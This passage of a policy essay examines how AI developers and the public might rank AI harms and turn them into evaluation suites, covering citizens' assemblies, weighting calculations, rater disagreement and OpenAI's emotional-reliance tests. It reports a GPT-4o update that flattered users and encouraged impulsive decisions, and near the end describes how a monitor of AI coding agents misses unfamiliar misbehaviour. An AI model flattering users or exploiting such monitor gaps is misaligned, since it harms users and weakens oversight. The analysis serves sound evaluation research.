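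All this takes time and money, and some people cannot take part unless somebody pays for their travel or for technical advice. The committee did not want a full debate on every routine decision, but it thought anyone who wanted to restrict participation should have to justify doing so. It believed that broad participation could prevent later disputes and so save as much time as it took, but it had little hard evidence for this. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the processes the committee used as examples, and that there was no clear definition of success.

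People can also exploit the process. A company that wants to postpone a rule can keep asking for more studies or meetings. An agency can hold hearings without considering what anyone says, which the committee called "illusory deliberation".

### Advice that governments rejected

Even genuine deliberation may have no effect on policy. In the early 1990s the California Comparative Risk Project brought together a wide range of participants to advise the state on regulatory priorities. They gave weight to social welfare, including harms such as anxiety that only the sufferer can assess. Some trade organisations complained that the project had played down "the traditional role of science", and prominent newspapers repeated the criticism. The governor rejected the project's approach almost immediately.

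In another case, an agency spent months negotiating a rule on chemical by-products of water disinfection with the groups the rule would affect. One important party refused to join the talks, then persuaded the US Senate to override the result.

An organisation can reduce this danger by promising, before the first meeting, to answer each recommendation publicly and give reasons for any it rejects. It could still reject all of them, but participants would know the terms before giving up their time.

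### The Carnegie Mellon ranking method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a more structured method, which produces a ranking. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, divide the work between experts and the people who do the ranking:

1. Experts decide which risks to compare and which attributes matter, such as expected deaths or how well scientists understand the risk.
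2. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks as wholes.
4. Each participant also states how much each attribute matters, and a calculation turns these answers into a second ranking.
5. Participants compare their two rankings, discuss the risks, agree on a group ranking, and then revise their own.

The fourth step can expose a contradiction. Suppose a mother ranks cyberattacks first but says she cares most about whether victims could have protected themselves. If the calculation puts faked nudes first, she has to decide whether her original ranking or her account of her values was wrong.

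*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on an invented school with 22 health and safety risks. In the study, 218 risk managers ranked risks to the school's pupils. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, and participants were very satisfied with their groups' decisions. Different groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about the importance of the attributes. That can happen when one risk is worse than another in nearly every respect, because people then rank the two in the same order whatever they value most. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of "high-variance" risks.

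These results show that people can use the method and arrive at stable rankings, but not that the rankings are right. Everyone read the same sheets, so an error in a sheet would affect both procedures and every group. The 218 participants also managed risks for a living. A developer would need to test the method again with people who have suffered the harms in question, and in other countries. Researchers have tested it outside the United States at least once. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in which five groups of eight or nine Chinese participants ranked ten environmental hazards.

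The people who write the sheets can strongly influence the ranking. A sheet on faked nudes could give the number of images found each month or the number of girls who stopped going to school. Both figures could be accurate and still lead to different rankings. The method's developers told the EPA, which funded some of their work, that a ranking's credibility would depend partly on the quality of the materials. They also planned an experiment to compare full sheets with short descriptions and bare tables of numbers. An AI developer could have its own staff write one set of sheets and a victims' organisation write another, then give each set to half the groups. If the rankings differed, the wording would be a likely cause.

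Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, an update on the project, call producing good sheets "very labor intensive", because the team has to gather information on each risk and then put every sheet through intensive review. Sheets for AI would also go out of date quickly. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck argue that decision makers need both the final order and a "thick description" of where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks caused difficulty.

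### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen partly by lot spend several days learning about an issue and then make recommendations. Interest in holding such assemblies on AI has grown. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one in Britain.

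*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. It wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 completed a survey and 177 were willing and available to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

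The adjustment corrected some of the bias among volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of survey respondents and 49% of volunteers, but 38% of the final group. Only about one in 40 of the people invited had volunteered, and they may have differed from everyone else in ways the organisers did not measure and so could not correct for, such as how much they already cared about AI.

Members heard from experts and politicians and chose issues on the first weekend, then wrote proposals on the second. They finished with 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

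The discussions covered harms that the earlier survey had missed. The survey measured concern about six problems: malicious use, deepfakes, privacy, uncontrollable AI, job losses and biased decisions. It did not cover dependence on AI, but the assembly made limiting dependence and protecting human contact part of one of its five main issues. Among survey respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its opening statement, the assembly called for limits on AI's power to make decisions alone, but none of its proposals dealt directly with losing control of AI.

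Like a poll, an assembly will probably miss people who have suffered an uncommon harm. If the harm had happened to one adult in 200, the chance that 40 randomly chosen adults would include at least one such person is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

An assembly on image abuse would therefore need to invite victims as witnesses or reserve places for them.

The organisers' role is a further concern. The EPFL AI Center partly funded the assembly, and one of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the main introduction to AI and spoke again on the second day. The assembly proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members also left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. None of this proves that the centre steered them. A separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the discussions, and members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of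 11. But people who have heard only one introduction to a subject cannot easily notice what it left out. To avoid this problem at a global level, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

The Swiss proposals are not binding. The EPFL AI Center calls them a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection, and plans to publicise them and explore how future initiatives could use them. No authority promised in advance to respond to them.

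California's government has made a somewhat stronger commitment to its own consultation. In *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the governor's office says residents' recommendations will help guide policy. Participants most strongly supported making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. However, the state opened the programme to every resident instead of choosing participants by lot, so people with strong views or spare time probably had more influence.

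### One evening at Harvard

Information can change opinions substantially in a single evening, particularly among people new to a subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

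Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose between broad bands and the median moved up by one.

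| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Familiarity made no clear difference to people's estimates before the event, but afterwards those who knew less tended to see more risk. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It could also be an effect of persuasion, since a good speaker can make people more confident in a claim whether or not it is true. The experts may have resisted because they had better counterarguments or because they had already heard the arguments. Only two of them changed their answers, which is too few to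 tell which explanation is right.

People who choose to attend a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and this audience's median answer beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The survey also had no comparison group, and one speaker made the main case. It therefore cannot show how the general public would react to a balanced discussion.

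The Harvard audience heard from a prominent critic of AI development and became more worried, while the Swiss assembly heard mainly from an AI centre and became more favourable. The choice of speakers may not explain the difference, but anyone organising a deliberation should guard against the possibility that it does. They could run several groups with different speakers and record opinions before and after. If the groups' conclusions varied with the speakers, the organisers would know not to present any of them as the public's considered view.

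### When a weight decides the ranking

A calculation can show whether two groups disagree about facts or values. The following example is invented. A developer wants to rank three harms and extends the likelihood-times-severity rule by scoring two kinds of severity from 0 to 100. Material severity covers losses such as money, property and physical health. Dignity severity covers losses such as humiliation and control over one's own life. The severity weight, w, determines how much each counts:

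priority = p × (w × material severity + (1 − w) × dignity severity)

Here p is the likelihood. With w at 0.9, one point of material severity counts as much as nine points of dignity severity. With w at 0.5, they count equally. Suppose the security specialists favour 0.9 and people who have suffered image abuse or dependence favour 0.5:

| Harm | p | Material severity | Dignity severity | Priority at w = 0.9 | Priority at w = 0.5 |
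|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a large cyberattack | 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| B: faked intimate images | 0.9 | 4 | 40 | 6.84 | 19.8 |
| C: dependence on a companion chatbot | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The specialists put the cyberattack first and the affected people put it last, although both groups accept every likelihood and severity in the table. To find the weight at which A and B tie, the developer writes each priority in terms of w:

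A: 0.1 × (90w + 10(1 − w)) = 1 + 8w

B: 0.9 × (4w + 40(1 − w)) = 36 − 32.4w

These are equal when 40.4w = 35, or w ≈ 0.87. The cyberattack ranks first at higher weights, and the faked images rank first at lower ones.

The developer can also calculate how far the likelihood of a cyberattack would have to change to reverse each group's order. At w = 0.5, the cyberattack's combined severity is 50, so it overtakes the faked images only if its likelihood exceeds 19.8 / 50, or about 0.40. At w = 0.9, its combined severity is 82, so it stays ahead as long as its likelihood is above 6.84 / 82, or about 0.083.

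For estimates between 0.083 and 0.40, the groups disagree about which harm comes first because their values differ. If every credible estimate falls between 0.1 and 0.3, further research on cyberattacks will not resolve this disagreement, and the groups should discuss the weight instead. If some credible estimates are as low as 0.05, the research is worth funding, because if those estimates prove correct, both groups would put the faked images first without changing their values.

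Discussing the weight means asking which losses people would trade for one another. The developer could put that question to a citizens' assembly that had heard from victims of both cyberattacks and image abuse, and have specialists estimate the likelihoods. The choice of scales would still need scrutiny. If the designer of the dignity scale had halved every score on it, the same weight of 0.5 would give the faked images a priority of only 10.8.

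### Averaging and what it hides

The groups may never agree on a weight, and the developer still has to plan its tests. Suppose it has 100 hours. It could work out what share of the total priority each group gives to each harm, then average the two:

| Harm | Specialists' share | Affected people's share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack | 39.0% | 14.4% | 26.7% |
| B: faked images | 32.5% | 56.9% | 44.7% |
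| C: dependence | 28.5% | 28.7% | 28.6% |

The averages for A and C are close. Both groups want to spend nearly the same share on dependence, but they are almost 25 points apart on the cyberattack, where the average matches neither group's view. A manager who saw only the last column could not tell that the groups agree on one and disagree on the other. This is a good reason to publish the shares for each group, in the spirit of the Carnegie Mellon team's "thick description".

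An average can also look like a compromise while reproducing one side's ranking. The average of the two weights is 0.7, which gives the faked images 13.3, dependence 8.0 and the cyberattack 6.6, the same order as the affected people's ranking.

Whoever defines the groups can also influence the result. If the developer counted its engineers, lawyers and security staff as three groups, all favouring 0.9, and the affected people as one, the cyberattack's average share would rise from 27% to 33% even though nobody had changed their mind. The developer should therefore fix the groups and their voting power before it sees any scores.

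### Floors and reserved categories

Another approach is to guarantee each group something that the others cannot vote away. One such guarantee is control over part of the list itself. Kahn and Kohli compare this to designing an aeroplane, where structural engineers should judge whether the wings are strong enough, passengers should judge whether the seats are comfortable, and neither should define the other's standard. In AI, people who have suffered image abuse would define that category and decide what belongs in it, while security specialists would do the same for cyberattacks. Kahn and Kohli leave open how to resolve conflicts between such groups.

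The other guarantee is a floor, a minimum amount of effort for every category. If the developer reserves 15 hours for each of the three harms, 55 hours remain. It divides these by the average shares:

A: 15 + 0.267 × 55 ≈ 29.7 hours

B: 15 + 0.447 × 55 ≈ 39.6 hours

C: 15 + 0.286 × 55 ≈ 30.7 hours

The floor changes little here, because all three harms already had substantial shares. It matters much more when a likelihood is very small. Suppose the developer adds a fourth harm, an AI-designed pathogen, with a likelihood of 0.0005 and the maximum severity of 100 on both scales. Its priority is 0.05 whatever the weight, and its average share is about 0.2%, or some 11 minutes out of 100 hours of testing. With a floor, it gets at least 15 hours. The share is so small partly because the severity scale stops at 100, so millions of deaths can score barely higher than a large cyberattack.

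Small groups benefit from a minimum for the same reason. Suppose a recommendation system outs one in every 2,000 users to their families. If the developer measures likelihood as the chance that a given user suffers the harm, the likelihood is also 0.0005. The harm may be devastating for a gay teenager, but it will receive only minutes of testing unless the developer sets a minimum.

Hours reserved as a floor for one harm are not available for another, so a long list of harms soon uses them up. Six categories with floors of 15 hours each would take 90 of the 100 hours, and seven would need 105. If the developer used all 24 subdomains of the MIT Repository, it could guarantee each one only about four hours.

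A floor also gives people a reason to split categories. If the security specialists divided cyberattacks into attacks on banks and attacks on hospitals, they would be guaranteed 30 hours instead of 15, whatever the scores were. The affected people could respond by separating faked photographs from faked videos. The groups would then argue over the list instead of the weight, so the developer needs a rule for when two harms are different enough to count separately. One reasonable test is whether finding and fixing them takes different work.

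A guaranteed number of hours does not ensure that the developer will use them well. A developer that thinks emotional dependence is a trivial problem could spend its 15 hours on easy tests that it expects to pass. The people for whom it reserved the category would need to see the tests, and be able to object, before testing began.

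## From priorities to an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is the set of tests that a developer or outside body runs on an AI system before or after release. A harm's rank has little effect on how the system behaves until someone writes a test for it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a useful example because OpenAI has published much of how it came to test for this harm.

### From an entry to a test

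A developer that wants to test whether a chatbot makes users emotionally dependent first has to define a bad reply, because the test examines the chatbot's replies rather than the users themselves. One example is a reply that encourages a lonely user to prefer the chatbot to his friends. Psychologists know which habits tend to precede isolation. People who have been dependent can point to the replies that drew them in, some of which would look like ordinary kindness to anyone else.

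The next step is to write the test prompts. A former user might suggest a realistic opening, such as a man saying he has cancelled dinner with his brother to stay in and chat. Engineers can write hundreds of variations and continue each one for dozens of messages.

The developer then chooses raters to judge the replies and sets a pass mark. A statistician can work out how strong the evidence from a result is. For example, a chatbot that fails on average one prompt in 100 still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 prompts in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). How many failures are acceptable is partly a question of values, and the people who would bear the harm have a claim to help answer it.

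Finally, the developer decides what to do if the model fails a test. It could delay the release, retrain the model, set stricter limits for children or merely publish the score. It should decide this before testing begins, when there is less pressure to excuse a bad result. Affected people can warn it about remedies that would cause harm of their own, as the abrupt withdrawal of GPT-4o did.

### How emotional reliance entered OpenAI's tests

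OpenAI noticed the risk more than a year before it made emotional reliance a standard test. The *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, reported that some testers seemed to be forming a bond with the model. One had written, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and that it would study the matter further. The company published test results for cyberattacks, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy, but not for emotional reliance.

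In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on ChatGPT's users. The heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but some staff thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months. The study could not show that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. But a reminder takes little effort to add, so even weak evidence might have justified one.

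On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly" off, but users in a small trial had liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The company had no release test for flattery, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

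OpenAI had measured whether users in the trial approved of the replies. The users may have been right about what they liked, but their approval is a poor guide to whether months of such replies would be good for them.

Some users came to serious harm. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) mentions Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who became delusional after asking ChatGPT to explain pi. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, admits that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and announces break reminders. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" and lists emotional reliance among the problems the company was working on.

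On 27 October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that OpenAI would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI did not say that the injuries caused the change, and its research had begun earlier. But about 14 months passed between the company's first published warning and this announcement, and people were hurt in the meantime.

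### What the scores measure

OpenAI's test uses an AI model to check whether replies break the company's policy on unhealthy attachment. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, so the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of about 95%. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any change of model was likely to bring some improvement.

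Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations that suggested emotional reliance. The two figures compare the new model with different older models, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to keep people among the graders. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the three mental health topics OpenAI tested.

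More than 170 clinicians helped with this work by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI also mentions user research, but does not say that people who had been dependent on a chatbot wrote or graded the tests. Such people would not all agree. The Decoder reports that a victim-support group has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o, while about 27% of posts from a campaign to keep the model showed clear emotional attachment to it. A developer should recruit raters from both the support group and the campaign.

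OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Its test cannot show what happens to these users, because a user could receive only approved replies for six months and still stop seeing friends. To find out, researchers would have to follow volunteers over time.

OpenAI has since made the test more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who respond to what the chatbot writes, because some problems emerge only in long conversations. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, the previous default model scored 0.989 for emotional reliance and its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.961. If each message failed independently, the share of 20-message conversations with at least one failure would be:

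previous model: 1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 0.20

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.55

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both shares lower. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI did not find this drop statistically significant. Still, a developer that accepts a 96% pass rate for messages may be accepting failures in much more than 4% of conversations.

The self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that trials with live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. Those trials are better evidence than the approval ratings it relied on in April 2025, but after that mistake OpenAI had promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when live trials looked good. It published no pass mark with the August scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed.

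### When raters disagree

Clinicians disagree despite their shared training, so a more varied group of raters is likely to disagree more. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this in *DICES Dataset*, using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 123 Americans of various ages and ethnicities, each of whom answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. They then removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most such datasets.

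A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority verdict was "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. A developer who replaced the experts with a majority vote would have passed about 105 conversations that the experts failed. The crowd was not necessarily wrong, because the experts came from the teams that write the rating guidelines and may have applied their own rules.

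Ratings also varied with the raters' backgrounds. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did. But age, sex and ethnicity only roughly indicate what a person has experienced, and the researchers did not select raters for having suffered a particular harm. A developer testing for dependence should ask raters directly about their experience of it.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that sincere disagreement is hard to separate from error. Some of the people they removed had given every conversation the same label. Most of these were probably not paying attention, but someone who honestly thought every conversation was safe would also have labeled them all the same way.

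### How a majority vote hides an objection

Suppose ten people rate 20 replies from a companion chatbot, and two of the raters have been dependent on such a chatbot. In four replies, the chatbot tells a lonely user, "You can always come to me first." Those two raters object each time because they remember how such lines kept them away from their friends. The other eight see only kindness. All ten agree that the remaining 16 replies are safe.

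| Scoring method | Share of replies rated safe |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each reply | 100% |
| Average of all ten raters | 96% |
| The two formerly dependent raters | 80% |

With a pass mark of 95%, the chatbot passes under the first two methods. Hiring 1,000 raters in the same proportions would not help, because each of the four replies would still win by 800 votes to 200.

The vote count also cannot distinguish a consistent objection from carelessness. Ten raters form 45 possible pairs. If two careless raters objected to each reply at random, the chance that the same pair objected to all four would be:

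(1/45)³ ≈ 1 in 91,000

A developer that keeps each rater's answers can see this pattern and ask the two raters for their reasons. They may be oversensitive, but they may have noticed something the others could not have recognised.

One solution is to require the chatbot to pass with every group separately. However, small groups produce noisy scores, so a safe chatbot could fail by chance. If it had a 5% chance of failing with each group, and the groups' results were independent, it would fail with at least one of 12 groups 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). The developer can reduce this problem by choosing a few relevant groups in advance and recruiting enough people from each.

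Researchers have also begun to score AI systems on how well they reproduce disagreement among raters. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, systems had to predict the spread of raters' answers and the answers of individual raters, instead of a single correct label.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose openly whose ratings count. The software learns from past ratings to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

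The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for identifying toxic comments. Compared with the raters in a large existing dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the representation of non-white people and 31.5 times that of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

The developer still picks the jury and could try different ones until its chatbot passed. Publishing the jury before the test would prevent that. The jurors' ratings are also only predictions, which differed from a person's real rating by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. A simulated juror is unlikely to raise an objection that no real rater has made.

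### Tests that communities write

Affected people can contribute more if they help write the tests. In the queer community audit, each group also chose a question to put to developers. Pranav and colleagues report that the participants who worried about old prejudices in therapists' transcripts questioned whether developers had checked for them. A developer could turn this question into pairs of prompts in which a man describes the same low mood after a break-up, once with a girlfriend and once with a boyfriend. The chatbot fails if it treats his sexuality as part of the problem only in the version with the boyfriend.

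A 30-minute exercise cannot produce hundreds of such pairs. The developer would need to pay participants for several sessions and have them check the engineers' variations, since a small change in wording can make a prompt unrealistic.

Communities could also keep some of their prompts from the developer until test day. Otherwise, the developer may train a model to pass the known prompts without making it safer in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution in one set of tests of attempts to get round the company's safeguards. Half the prompts came from an AI attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

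### Why some tests need specialists and secrecy

Few people can write a good test of whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon. For GPT-4o, OpenAI designed the questions and marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, a company experienced in working with dangerous biological agents. Biologists and novices answered questions about five stages of a biological attack, from idea to release. They were randomly assigned to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research version of the model that would not refuse dangerous questions. Comparing the groups' scores showed how much the AI helped.

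A detailed marking scheme for such a test could help an attacker, so the developer has to keep it secret. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of later models' training data. But the public then has to trust the company's account of the result, unless outside specialists can inspect the test. OpenAI had two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assess related risks from GPT-4o. Without seeing the questions, the public can still have a say in how much danger is acceptable, who the inspectors should be and what happens if a model fails.

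### Whose priorities the current suites reflect

The most demanding tests cover a short list of risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four that providers must always assess, according to CSET. The table compares them with the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks:

| Source | Risks |
|---|---|
| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
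| OpenAI, August 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |

Other companies have made similar choices. In 2025, Anthropic's framework set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covered both, as well as cyberattacks. It added harmful manipulation that September, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

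These lists overlap with the Delphi panel's fears about weapons and dangerous capabilities, but omit two of its other leading concerns, power centralisation and competition between developers. One reason is that no set of prompts can show how much power a company will gain from a model. The lists also omit the loss of jobs and human connection, which worried the public in Pew's survey much more than it worried AI experts.

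Besides its four named risks, the EU Code requires companies to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. A draft from March 2025 made it optional to consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected. The final text requires companies to consider such risks but leaves discrimination off the list of four, so a company has more room to conclude that its model poses no serious risk of that kind.

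The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is also narrow in scope, applying only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and not to AI systems built for particular uses. An app that makes fake nude images from people's photographs could therefore fall outside it if the app used a small image model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the legal obligations behind it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August.

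### Should the list be short?

A short list lets a company concentrate scarce specialists on disasters it could not undo. It also makes firm rules easier to set. When OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, its framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. A company would struggle to apply rules this strict to dozens of harms. Discrimination and fraud are already illegal in many places, while few laws deal specifically with an AI system that escapes human control.

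The main argument against a short list is that harms left off it receive serious attention only after they injure people. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Those tests did not stop the flattering version of GPT-4o because the danger lay in how the model responded to ordinary people. Some victims may eventually receive compensation under existing laws, but those laws would not have required OpenAI to test for flattery.

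A company can apply its strictest rules to a short list of risks and still test for others. Testing for emotional reliance requires far less secrecy than testing for biological weapons, and reserving a minimum number of hours for it would keep other tests from taking up all the time. Most of all, it needs a published pass mark and a consequence for missing it.

### Keeping the suite up to date

New harms appear after a company has written its tests. Incident databases can reveal some of them, and Rowe and colleagues propose their Reddit method as an early warning of others. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

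Automated monitors are best at finding problems already described in their instructions. OpenAI tested this on its monitor for misbehaviour by AI coding agents. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. Researchers removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then showed it examples of that kind. It still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these. Reading a random sample of lower-rated cases would help them notice a new kind of misbehaviour sooner.

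Each category also needs someone responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the Code must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Developers should record whom they consulted, so that others can see whose judgement a test reflects. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a format with a field for raters' demographics. For a test of dependence on chatbots, the record should also include whether raters had been dependent on one, what instructions they received and how often they disagreed. The record should describe groups rather than individuals, since a detailed profile could identify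 someone.

A developer that rejects a proposed category should publish the proposal, its reasons for rejecting it and a date for reviewing the decision. In August 2024, OpenAI could have written that signs of attachment appeared benign, that it would not yet test for emotional reliance, and that it would review this decision after its study of heavy users. It would then have had to respond publicly to the study's results in March 2025, a month before the flattering update.
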